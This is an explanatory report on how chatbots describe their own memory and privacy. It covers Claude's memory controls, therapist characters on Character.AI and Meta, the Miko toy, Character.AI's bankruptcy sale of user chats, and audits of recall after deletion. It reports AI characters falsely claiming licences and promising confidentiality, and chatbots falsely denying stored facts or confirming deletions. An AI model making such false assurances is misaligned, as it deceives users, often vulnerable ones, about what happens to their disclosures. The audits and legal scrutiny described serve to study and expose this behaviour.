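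Since 25 August 2026, users have been able to read, edit or delete each of these entries from a list of topics in the settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of correcting an employer's old name once, so that every later conversation has the right one. Users can also pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops Claude from using or adding to them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all.

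Users can also type a request for Claude to remember, change or forget something, and according to the help page, the change will apply to the next conversation. Claude can therefore truthfully say that it has forgotten a fact, which Grok apparently could not do in April 2025. Anthropic can't simply ban all such confirmations to prevent false ones, because some of them are correct.

If the man with diabetes used Claude, it would not save his diagnosis by default. The first time Claude declined to save a sensitive topic, it would show him a notice that let him turn on memory for such topics. With that setting on, a notice would appear each time Claude saved one. Old versions of the mobile app cannot show these notices, and on those versions Claude doesn't save sensitive topics at all. Anthropic promises no notice when Claude saves ordinary facts, so a user may discover them only by opening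 the list.

If the man then asked Claude to forget his diabetes, he could check that the entry was gone from the list. But Monday's chat would still exist, and on a paid plan Claude could find it by searching. If Claude said "I've forgotten your diagnosis," that would be true of the saved memories, but it might mention the diagnosis again if he later asked what they had discussed on Monday. He could at least see from the tool call where the information came from.

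The rules about what Claude may save are now so complicated that a short description of them is likely to be wrong. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared extracted prompts for two versions of Claude. In the newer one, income, savings balances and debts count as sensitive financial details, but rent, loan payments, budgets and savings goals do not, so Claude may store them. If a user mentioned a salary of $60,000 and a rent of $1,500, Claude could save the rent but, by default, not the salary, so it would be false for Claude to say "I don't save financial information." Breunig thought the extra detail suggested that there had been enough incidents to justify a rewrite.

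### How Claude learns whether memory is on

Claude can answer a question about its memory correctly only if its context contains the relevant setting. The published prompt doesn't include that setting. The 9 November 2026 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) only lists memory among the features a user can switch on or off, as the Opus 4.8 prompt did in May.

Claude seems to receive the memory setting in a part of its prompt that Anthropic does not publish. *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Kuberwastaken, 2026), posted on 10 June, is a longer copy of the prompt than the one Anthropic publishes. It says that Claude has a memory system but has no memories of this person because "the user has not enabled Claude's memory in Settings". Outsiders can't check this line against an official text, but other passages in the copy closely match prompts that Anthropic has published.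 The line also fits what Claude told Willison about receiving its memory notes in a separate block.

With such a line in its context, Claude can give an accurate answer and the reason for it, without guessing as Bing Chat apparently did in 2023. But the line has to be right for every setting. A user who has paused memory still has saved entries, so if the service sent the same line in that case, Claude would wrongly deny having them. Past-chat search also has its own switch, so Claude might have no saved memories and still be able to open an old conversation.

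A vendor may also have to remove a denial from its prompt when the product changes. Anthropic's May 2025 prompt instructed Claude to tell dissatisfied users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation", as Willison noted. This was a reasonable description of the product at the time. Three months later, Claude could search past chats, so a subscriber given that message could have asked about the same conversation the next day and got an answer. By June 2026, the matching passage in Kuberwastaken's copy no longer included the denial and mentioned only the thumbs-down button for sending feedback.

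The effect of deleting a chat has also changed. Under the older system, which some Enterprise customers still have, information from a deleted chat disappears from Claude's memory summary within 24 hours. Under the system introduced in July 2026, deleting a chat leaves the saved entries in place. The correct answer to "If I delete this chat, will you forget it?" therefore depends on which system the user has.

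Claude Opus 5 probably learned the old answer, because its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. Under the published prompt, which Anthropic uses in some chats without web search, Claude should send the user to the support site. When web search is on, Claude should search Anthropic's documentation before answering, according to Kuberwastaken's copy. Either approach should be more reliable than answering from training, as long as Claude recognises that the question is about the product.

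### Forbidding a claim or showing the action

Jancar's Gemini conversation and spijdar's posted text suggest that Google discouraged Gemini from admitting that it used stored information. xAI's rule instead barred Grok from claiming to have discarded such information. The rule mostly blocked statements that Grok had no way to make true.

The table below shows how the two designs would affect the man with diabetes. The Grok entries use the rules from spring 2025, which may have changed.

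| What he asks | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| "Have you deleted my diagnosis?" | Must not say yes, and should explain the controls | May say yes, and he can check the list of topics |
| "How did you know about it?" | May explain, and the book icon shows old chats the reply referred to | May explain, and any search of past chats appears as a tool call |
| "Will you save what I say next?" | Must not say no | Saves health details only if he has turned this on, and shows a notice |
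| "Does the company still have it?" | Has no specific instruction | Should refer him to the support site |

A ban protects users who never open the settings, and the vendor only has to add a sentence to the prompt. But it works only when the model follows it, and users can't tell when it doesn't. Because the ban covers only certain statements, it would not stop Grok from saying that it knew nothing about the man's health while Monday's chat was in its memory. It may also block a correct answer. If he has just removed Monday's chat through the menu and asks whether Grok has forgotten the diagnosis, Grok still isn't allowed to confirm that it has.

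When a model's actions are visible, users don't have to rely only on what it says it did, but they do have to look at the display and understand it. The LessWrong case showed that a visible tool call does not prove that a deletion worked, so the user still has to open the list to check. If Claude wrote "Done" without calling any tool, the user would have to notice that the tool call was missing from the screen, which is much harder than spotting an error message.

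Conversely, a user who sees no search tool call may conclude that Claude's reply used nothing from the past, even though a saved memory could have influenced it. Anthropic promises on its help page that searches of past chats will appear as tool calls, but it does not say there that every use of a saved memory will.

A vendor could combine the two designs. The prompt could let the model confirm a deletion only after the memory software reports success, and the app could display that report with the name of the deleted entry. The model's confirmation would then matter less, because the user could read the result beside it.

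Claude's incognito chats are not saved to its memory or the user's chat history. But on Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days, and the organisation's owners can export them. Claude can therefore correctly tell an employee that it won't remember an incognito chat, and the employee could still be wrong to assume that their employer will never read it.

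## Therapy bots, companions and toys that promised confidentiality

The clearest examples of false privacy promises come from AI characters that play therapists. These promises are about whether the chat is stored, so they can be false even if the model forgets everything when the chat ends.

### The complaint about therapist characters

On Character.AI, people create AI characters and talk to them. Meta AI Studio offers similar characters through Instagram. *Here’s how Character.AI’s new CEO plans to address fears around kids’ use* (Duffy, 2025) describes Character.AI characters ranging from romantic partners to language tutors, along with a "Therapist" that called itself a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy).

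In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), a US association of consumer groups, and 21 other organisations asked regulators to investigate both platforms. They sent the CFA's complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards. The complaint is dated 10 June, and the coalition filed it on 12 June, according to the CFA's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025).

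The testers tried the most popular therapist character on each platform. Character.AI's "Therapist", which had over 46 million interactions, claimed to have practised since 1999. When a tester asked whether private information they shared would stay confidential, it replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential," but made an exception for disclosure required by a subpoena or other legal process.

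Meta's "Therapyy" went further, describing the conversation as "completely confidential", compliant with the US medical privacy law HIPAA, and never shared with anyone. The complaint also reproduces a chat that a 404 Media journalist had with another Meta character that April. She asked only whether it was a licensed therapist. The character said yes, added without being asked that everything they discussed was confidential, and asked how that made her feel about sharing what was on her mind.

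The table compares the promises with the companies' terms and policies as the complaint describes them, and with the disclaimers on screen.

| | Character.AI's "Therapist" | Meta's "Therapyy" |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Confidential, except under legal process | Completely confidential, and never shared with anyone |
| Uses the company allowed itself | Training models, creating products, marketing, and combining chats with data from other sources | Advertising, product development, and sharing with third parties |
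| Disclaimer | "This is not a real person or licensed professional", and no substitute for professional advice | "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." |

The evidence for the promises is good, because the testers held the conversations themselves and attached screenshots. The second row is the coalition's reading of long legal documents, and the coalition wanted regulators to act. The coalition claims that both companies could sell the data to other companies. But according to a later filing by state attorneys general, Character.AI's policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", though the filing may quote a different version of the policy from the one the coalition read.

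The promises of confidentiality would be false even if the companies had no right to sell users' data. A human therapist's sessions would not be confidential if the therapist used them to develop and advertise products.

A policy shows what a company may do with a chat, but not necessarily what it does. In the 18 days after the testers stopped using Character.AI, they received emails promoting ten therapist characters. The company had evidently used some record of their activity, but it would have needed only the name of the character they had talked to, not anything they had typed. The evidence on training is better, because Character.AI's own documentation confirms that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

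### How a role produces the promise

To make a character on Character.AI, a creator fills in a name, a tagline, a description, a greeting, a voice and some tags. The company's language model then writes the replies. A character could therefore promise confidentiality even if nobody wrote that promise or decided that the character should make it.

Suppose a man opens a chat with a therapist character and asks, "Is this private?" In the text that language models learn from, therapists usually answer this question by saying yes and explaining the legal exceptions. The model continues the scene in the same way, confabulating a promise of confidentiality in professional wording.

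The answer from Character.AI's "Therapist" fits this explanation. It mentioned subpoenas, which are a real exception to confidentiality for human therapists. A reply based on Character.AI's own policy would have mentioned training and marketing.

The coalition's testers also created a character called "Trauma therapist" and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. When a tester asked about its licence, the character claimed to have one in North Carolina and gave the number 5255. The testers found nobody with that number in the state board's register.

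If the model received the description, its assigned role affected the answer more than the word "unlicensed" did. That would be a warning to vendors, because a model that ignores "unlicensed" might also ignore "the company stores these chats". But the test was a single conversation, and the tester had prompted the false answer by writing that they were "glad to see you are a licensed therapist". A fairer test would ask "Do you have a licence?" in many new chats, with and without "unlicensed" in the description.

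The coalition asked ChatGPT similar questions, and it did not claim to be licensed or to offer this kind of confidentiality. So a language model can answer such questions without making the promise, at least when it is playing a general assistant. The coalition argued that Character.AI and Meta could easily make their characters answer truthfully too. It noted that Character.AI already prevented people from creating some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler.

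"Easily" may be optimistic. A vendor could instruct the model to step out of its role when a user asks about privacy and explain that the company keeps the chat, but, as with xAI's rule against confirming deletions, this would work only if the model followed the instruction. Users who enjoy role-play might also dislike the interruption. However, the character would need to break off only when a user asked about privacy or when it was about to promise it, and a two-sentence pause in a story would do less harm than a false promise of privacy to someone deciding whether to describe a suicide attempt.

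### The Texas investigation and the disclaimer defence

Two months after the complaint, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating both platforms for possible deceptive trade practices. He announced the investigation on 18 August in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025).

Most of the announcement was about characters posing as mental health professionals, but it also addressed privacy. SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025) quotes Paxton's office accusing chatbots of claiming to offer "private, trustworthy counseling services". Bloomberg Law reported that the office also objected to the services logging and tracking conversations to develop their algorithms.

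The companies base their defence on disclaimers that users are talking to an AI or to somebody who isn't real. This reasonably answers the charge of impersonation, because a person who has read that the therapist is not a licensed professional has good reason to doubt its licence number. According to the complaint, however, Character.AI printed the disclaimer in smaller text than the words "I'm a licensed CBT therapist".

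It is a much weaker answer to the charge about confidentiality. If an actor dressed as a priest heard real confessions from a theatre audience, everyone would know he was not a priest, and they might enjoy the scene for that reason. They still wouldn't know that the theatre was recording them and might use the recordings in its advertising.

The tester who asked Character.AI's "Therapist" about confidentiality was asking a practical question before sharing anything. Neither the character nor the disclaimer gave the true answer, and a user would have had to leave the chat and read the privacy policy to find it. The companies could reply that anyone who knows the therapist is invented should assume its promises are invented too, but this is fair only to a user who is playing along with a story.

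Meta warns users that some messages may be inaccurate, which would include a false promise of confidentiality. But the warning applies equally to every message, so it gives users no particular reason to doubt that promise.

Character.AI's disclaimer could even make matters worse. Some readers might conclude that because the character isn't a real person, nobody can repeat what they say, and feel safer confiding in it than in a friend. Others might correctly conclude that because no licensed professional is involved, there is no professional duty of confidentiality.

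Both disclaimers also disappeared from the screen after the first few messages, according to the complaint. The emails Character.AI sent to bring users back included part of a character's message but no disclaimer. Someone who returned to a long conversation after such an email could disclose something painful without having seen either disclaimer for weeks.

An experiment could measure how much the disclaimer's wording matters. Researchers could show one group the existing disclaimer and another the sentence "The company stores this chat and may use it to train its models". After participants chatted with a character that promised confidentiality, the researchers would ask them whether the company kept the text. If 40% of the first group and 90% of the second answered correctly, the existing disclaimer would have failed to explain retention, even if it had made clear that the therapist was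 fictional.

Later coverage of Character.AI's troubles reports no outcome for Texas's investigation. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, from December 2026, mentions the investigation without giving a result, and also mentions a lawsuit by Pennsylvania over characters that posed as doctors.

The concerns in the 2025 complaint were still unresolved for Character.AI in October 2026. A lawyer for a group of states told a court that the states were negotiating a settlement over allegations that the company's chatbots had impersonated licensed medical professionals, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. CNA also listed a US government investigation but did not connect it to the complaint.

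### Miko 3 and children's secrets

A disclaimer is even less useful with a talking toy, because the parent reads it, not the child who hears the promise of confidentiality.

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group had tested four toys with AI chatbots, marketed for children aged 3 to 12, according to a summary in Data Privacy and Security Insider. The toys were a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear, a small plastic robot and Miko 3, a larger robot that told testers that secrets were safe with it.

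But Miko, the company that makes the robot, warned buyers that it "may share some data with third-party game developers and advertising partners", according to The National (2025). Its privacy policy also allowed it to collect data on users' "emotional states". Two US senators later asked the company to explain that phrase in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office.

The warning does not prove that Miko passed on anybody's secrets, because "some data" may not include what a child says. But a toy can't truthfully give a general assurance of safety if its maker has reserved the right to share data without saying exactly which.

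A six-year-old might tell the robot that she broke a vase and ask it not to tell. She would probably take its promise to mean that her mother won't find out. Her mother might care more about whether an advertiser learns what her daughter is afraid of. The toy's assurance appears to cover both, and the child can't check either. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Rachel Franz, a programme director at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called it ridiculous to expect young children to avoid the potential harms of such toys, which in her view include invading their privacy and creating false trust.

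A company can also expose conversations unintentionally. After the PIRG report, staff for Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn recorded the network traffic between a Miko 3 and the company's servers. They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses, according to Blumenthal's office. The files contained Miko's side of thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of discussions with children, going back to December 2025.

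The exposed files apparently did not include the children's own voices, but a robot's reply can reveal what a child said. If the robot said, "I'm sorry your dad moved out, Emma," a stranger could learn the child's name and that her father had moved out without hearing her speak.

Miko had earlier promised the senators that it would practise data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than it needs. When they asked whether it complied with the federal law on children's online privacy, it cited its certification under a programme called kidSAFE. In their second letter, the senators questioned both answers, asking what testing kidSAFE had done on the devices, which companies received data from Miko's products, and why. A certificate is weak evidence of secure storage unless the certifier examined the storage. The senators' staff had found the open files through what they called preliminary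 testing.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month and planned to license its technology to Disney and sell the chatbot business. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company stored every exchange between users and characters on its servers, so a buyer could acquire years of conversations.

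Two court filings that month quoted Character.AI chatbots promising privacy. On 14 October, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia cited a therapist character that had told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The testers came from the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, according to Jones. The two groups' report, *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, January 2026), examined five of the platform's therapy characters.

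On 27 October, the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, quoted a chatbot that had described itself as a "safe, confidential space" and promised, "I won’t share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Users who asked about privacy could still get such answers more than a year after the complaint to the FTC.

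Even if a character never repeated a conversation to another user, the company could still share all of it with someone else. According to the Trustee's filing, the privacy policy was "ambiguous" and warned in places that the company might disclose personal information. The policy also allowed the transfer of that information if someone bought the company.

Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Even if it did, the chatbots' statements were still false, and they would be worse because the company would be relying on a written permission that the chatbots contradicted in conversation.

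The date of the permission also matters, because Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes. If a man had confided in "Therapist" in June 2025, he would have based his expectations on the character's promise and on the policy at the time, if he had read it. A clause that first appeared a year later would be weak evidence that he had agreed to a sale.

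The Trustee and the states asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on whether a company can sell personal data and under what conditions. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, and the Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November.

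By then, Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose founders had registered it on 13 November, one day before its selection. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms, though Texas did not join them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to registered minors.

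Character.AI had linked each chat to a user's profile, internet address and other data, including risk scores for users it had flagged. Under the proposed contract, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. The attorneys general contrasted this with the policy's statement that the company did not sell personal information. They asked the court to exclude children's chats, other sensitive data and models trained on such data from any sale.

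Their reading of the contract was less reassuring than the company's public position. Character.AI had said when it filed for bankruptcy that its privacy policy would continue to protect users' data, according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*. In October, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy but could change its practices if users consented. She thought customers should have to opt in before a sale. The rules that bind the buyer will depend on the final contract and any conditions the court imposes.

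On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid it valued at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the venture fund Octave was behind the buyer, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

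Character.AI insisted that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The distinction is real, since many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for months, and a company that runs the service has a use for old chats that a data broker does not. But the man who confided in "Therapist" in June 2025 would still find that a company he had never heard of held what he had said about his drinking or his divorce. The character had mentioned subpoenas as the only exception to its promise.

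The deal partly addresses the states' objection by excluding the accounts and data of users under 18. Data from a 15-year-old who had signed up as an adult could still be transferred, unless the company had identified the account as a minor's. The announcement did not mention a ban on resale or an obligation to honour deletion requests. It said only that the buyer was committed to high privacy standards.

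The buyer would also receive Character.AI's models. Jones, who was writing to persuade the court to pause the sale, argues that removing children's chats from the sale would not remove what the company had built from them, because models can memorise training data. He cites two FTC orders, one against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo and the other against the photo app Everalbum, that required the companies to destroy models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that Character.AI used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from, so the court could ask to see them.

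*State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the attorneys general and the privacy ombudsman asked to delay the hearing on the sales by seven days. The court had scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both deals around the end of the month. As of 5 December, the sales still needed the judge's approval, so no chatbot could have accurately told an adult user which company would hold their conversations in January.

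## Audits comparing what chatbots report with what they remember

Screenshots and forum posts show that chatbots misdescribe their memory, but not how often, because people who get a correct answer have little reason to post it. In an audit, researchers put known information into an account, ask the chatbot what it remembers, and compare its answers with that information.

The most detailed audit so far is FORGETMENOT, which Jarin and colleagues ran in June and July 2026 on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They had hoped to test other services too, but Grok's bot detection disrupted their automated browser, Mistral allowed too few messages a day, and Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study.

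### How the audit worked

The team invented two people and gave each values for 83 attributes, such as blood type, income, home address, immigration status and criminal record. A program then posed as one of these people and chatted with each service through its website. The study included about 3,800 conversations.

In the ordinary-use condition, the invented person mentioned the details while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email, and never asked the chatbot to remember anything. In the pasted-text condition, the person pasted in an email or document containing the details and words such as "remember", then asked the chatbot to rewrite or summarise it. Someone who does this probably wants only the rewrite or summary, but the chatbot may treat "remember" as an instruction.

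The team then questioned the chatbots with all memory on, after deleting only the chats, and after deleting the persistent memory too. They waited 48 hours after deletion to give the changes time to take effect.

The researchers used three methods to find out what a service still had after they deleted the chats. They read the visible list of memories, if there was one, asked the chatbot "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately, for example whether it remembered the user's blood type and, if so, what it was. They counted an attribute as stored if any method revealed it at least once.

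### What the chatbots left out

The team found 67 of the 83 attributes in ChatGPT's memory after ordinary use. When asked the general question, ChatGPT listed 26 of them and left out the other 41 (61%). The table gives the figures for all five services, with the published percentages converted into numbers of attributes. Replika's total is calculated from the average for the five services.

| Service | In the visible list | In the general answer | In answers about single attributes | Found by any method | Missing from the general answer |
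|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 41 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 14 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 18 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 14 |

ChatGPT left out some kinds of information more than others. In its general answer, it gave mostly demographic, household and family details, but the team found 91% of the health attributes and all of the financial ones in its memory. A woman with a bowel disease who asked ChatGPT what it remembered might read a list about her age, job and children and conclude that it had stored nothing about her health.

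The best way to check also depended on the service. The list in Claude's settings showed four times as many attributes as its general answer. With Replika, asking worked slightly better than reading the list. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes in a list, so users could only ask.

Jarin and colleagues say that visible memory reveals around 20% less than the services store. This figure understates the gap because it is a share of all 83 attributes, most of which some services never stored. Together, the visible memory lists left out 117 of the 203 attributes found in the table, or 58%.

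The totals probably overstate what a user would discover in one sitting, because an attribute counted even if it turned up only once in repeated tests. They may also omit stored attributes that none of the three methods revealed.

Some results changed when the pasted text included the word "remember." ChatGPT's general answer was about as incomplete as before, listing 28 of 70 stored attributes. Claude's improved from 5 of 26 to 29 of 39. Copilot's list went from empty to 33 attributes, so it may mainly display information that Copilot treats as something the user asked it to keep.

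### Omissions and false denials

A chatbot that names 26 of the 67 facts it has stored has omitted 41, but it makes a false denial only if it says that it has stored nothing else. The figures for the general question measure omission. Some omission is reasonable, since few people who ask a casual question want to read 67 facts about themselves, but it is still a problem for ChatGPT users who follow OpenAI's advice to check the chatbot's memory by asking.

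The audit also found that Copilot falsely denied having stored a user's date of birth when the team asked about it after deleting the chats. Copilot then gave the date in response to adversarial prompts, which pressured it or gave it a task that required the fact. It is very unlikely to have guessed, because a person aged between 20 and 70 could have any of about 18,000 birth dates. The date wasn't in Copilot's visible memory either, so an ordinary user who checked both that list and the chatbot's answer would have wrongly concluded that Copilot hadn't stored it.

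As in the nut allergy example, Copilot's denial may have been true of its context at that moment, but it was false about the product.

Similarly, the audit found that Replika, with all memory on, never gave the user's legal name when asked directly but gave it in 75% of its replies to two kinds of adversarial prompt. It revealed health attributes every time a task required them, and at no other time. Copilot likewise revealed the user's age only in response to a task.

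These cases are harder to interpret because a chatbot can withhold a fact without denying that it has it, as when it says "I can't share that for privacy reasons." Gemini cited privacy, safety or policy in 27.5% of its replies to adversarial prompts, and Replika in 2.5%. Any estimate of false denials has to exclude these refusals. The team uses one label for replies that disclose nothing, whether the chatbot refuses or says "I do not know", and doesn't report a rate of false denials.

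The questions about single attributes revealed 59 of ChatGPT's 67 stored attributes. The other eight appeared in its list or its general answer, but ChatGPT never gave the correct value when the team asked for it directly. Gemini had three such attributes, Copilot four, Claude five and Replika nine. Some of these 29 cases may be false denials, while others may be refusals or wrong values.

ChatGPT's answers were also inconsistent. It revealed 71% of the attributes at least once, but gave the correct value in 35% of its replies about single attributes. This means that when asked about an attribute it revealed at least once, it failed to give the correct value about half the time. Many of these failures could be false denials. But ChatGPT would also have failed half the time if it had stored each of these attributes for only one of the two invented people, and "I don't know" would then have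 been correct for the other.

Jarin and colleagues could probably settle this with the data they already have. For each account, they would count how often the chatbot said it didn't know a fact that it had demonstrably stored. If 50 stored facts produced 150 replies, of which 90 were correct, 15 were refusals, 5 were wrong values and 40 were "I don't know", the false denial rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%.

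In the pasted-text condition, Gemini acknowledged saving the information in 82% of attempts, but the team found only 45% of the attributes after deleting the chats. Claude acknowledged saving it in 21% of attempts, and the team found 47% of the attributes. For identifiers such as names and phone numbers, Claude's figures were 12% and 50%.

Gemini may therefore have claimed to save things it didn't save, and Claude may have saved things without saying so. The percentages aren't fully comparable, since the first is a share of attempts and the second counts any attribute that turned up at least once. Some of what Gemini "saved" may also have existed only in the chats the team deleted.

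### Recall after deletion

After deleting the chats, the team also deleted the persistent memory and asked again. The table shows the share of replies that gave the correct value before and after this final deletion. The "before" figures for Replika are estimates from the published averages.

| Service | Ordinary use, direct questions | Ordinary use, adversarial prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, adversarial prompts |
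|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 18.2% → 6.4% | 45.5% → 28.3% | 23.9% → 9.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 6.1% → 2.9% | 21.4% → 7.9% | 16.8% → 3.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 14.5% → 13.7% | 33.3% → 1.9% | 20.3% → 2.3% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 6.9% → 0.3% | 19.4% → 5.0% | 13.9% → 2.5% |
| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 24% → 12.1% | about 21% → 17.8% | about 19% → 18.2% |

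Jarin and colleagues conclude that complete deletion substantially reduces recall but is unreliable. Recall did fall substantially for Claude and mostly for Gemini. But after ordinary use, deletion made almost no difference to Copilot's recall, and ChatGPT's correct replies to direct questions fell by only about a quarter. ChatGPT could still give details including the user's ulcerative colitis and the approval of a US work visa.

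The team waited only two days, and OpenAI allows itself 30 days for some deletions, so these results don't show that the companies kept the information permanently. But if a user asks two days after deleting everything, the answer "I have no information about you" could still be false.

After ordinary use, Copilot's list of memories was empty, so the "delete all" button may have had nothing to delete, while the hidden information stayed in place. After the text was pasted in, the list held 33 attributes, which the button may have removed. This doesn't fully explain why Copilot could recall very little after the deletion, because it also had information on at least 15 attributes that weren't in the list.

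Gemini's figures need particular care because the accounts lacked the option to delete all its memories. The team instead repeated the steps it had used to delete the chats. If those steps left 28 attributes behind the first time and almost none the second, Google may have taken a while to process the first deletion.

In all these tests, the team deleted memories through the settings rather than by asking the chatbots. The results therefore measure how well those settings work. They don't show how often a chatbot falsely reports a deletion, as ChatGPT apparently did in May 2025.

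### Other explanations for the results

The chatbots might have guessed some of the answers. The invented users had uncommon details, such as a rare disease, that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess, but gender and marital status have only a few likely answers. A better check is to ask the same questions on an account that has never received the information.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research systems with memory could still reveal a secret after the researchers deleted it from the memory. A single question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, because summaries and other derived notes still contained it. Matched systems that had never received the secret never revealed it.

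FORGETMENOT has no such control, but Claude's results are a rough substitute. After deletion, Claude correctly answered 0.6% of the same questions about the same invented people in the ordinary-use condition. Guessing could explain ChatGPT's 26.7% only if ChatGPT guessed far more often than Claude, or much more accurately.

The team used another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether each reply disclosed the correct value. Its verdicts matched human ones in 99% of a sample of 500 replies. A 1% error rate can't explain ChatGPT's results, but it matters when disclosure rates are close to zero. If GPT-4.1 misclassified one in 100 replies that disclosed nothing, that alone would produce a rate higher than Claude's 0.6%. The claim that all five services still revealed something after deletion is therefore less certain for Claude than for ChatGPT, Copilot or Replika.

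The audit could also have caused ChatGPT to save deleted facts again. If ChatGPT correctly replied that the user had ulcerative colitis, the service might have saved that fact from the new chat. One surviving fact could then have produced several correct answers. Re-saving can't explain the first correct answer after deletion, though a guess could. The team could check for this effect by counting only the first reply about each attribute. In the earlier comparison, re-saving might have made the visible lists longer, which would have narrowed the gap between them and the other methods.

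The test used only two invented people, so one unusual account can have a large effect on the average. If deletion had failed badly on one ChatGPT account, with correct replies in 53% of cases, and worked perfectly on the other, with 0%, the average would still be about 27%. The team tested only free accounts, so paying users may get different results.

Finally, the products were changing. Claude moved from a memory summary to separate entries in the middle of the study. This may partly explain why its general answer was so much fuller in one condition than in the other, if the team tested one before the change and the other after.

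### Asking a model to forget

Other researchers have tested what happens when a user asks for deletion in the conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it would not retain the fact but later referred to it, because it was still in the chat history. In a similar example, a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and ChatGPT brought it up in the next exchange. Ohrimenko reported the behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

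These are individual examples, but Ohrimenko also ran an experiment with two small OpenAI models outside the ChatGPT product. The models received ten facts about each of 100 invented people, along with instructions to remove information when a user asked. Both models answered every question about a fact correctly before being asked to remove it. After the request, one still answered correctly 96% of the time and the other 98.5%.

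This happened because the earlier conversation remained in the context, and the request to forget a fact usually repeats it. On a second set of questions, about fictitious authors, one model's accuracy even rose from 89% to 95% after the requests. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests had moved the facts closer to the questions in the context. A Gemini user had the same worry about a request to forget being kept in the prompt as a note.

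Deleting only the user's original message doesn't solve the problem either. If a man writes that he lives in Paris and the model recommends running routes along the Seine, the recommendation still reveals where he lives. Ohrimenko's program records which earlier messages were in the context when the model wrote each reply. When the user deletes a message, the program also deletes every reply that drew on it, every reply that drew on those replies, and so on. With this program, the models' accuracy on deleted facts about the invented people fell to 2.5%, compared with 1% to 1.7% for models with no memory.

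*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems that developers can add to a language model. Simulated users made 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation also had a second version without the requests, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored. No system passed the test for more than about two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

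A system failed the test if it kept the information, deleted too much, couldn't learn a similar fact later, or revealed the information under an attack. A failure therefore doesn't always mean that a user could easily get the fact back. But the assistant in these conversations followed a script that confirmed every request, and a consumer chatbot built on the same systems would often be wrong if it did the same.

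### What ChatGPT saves without a request

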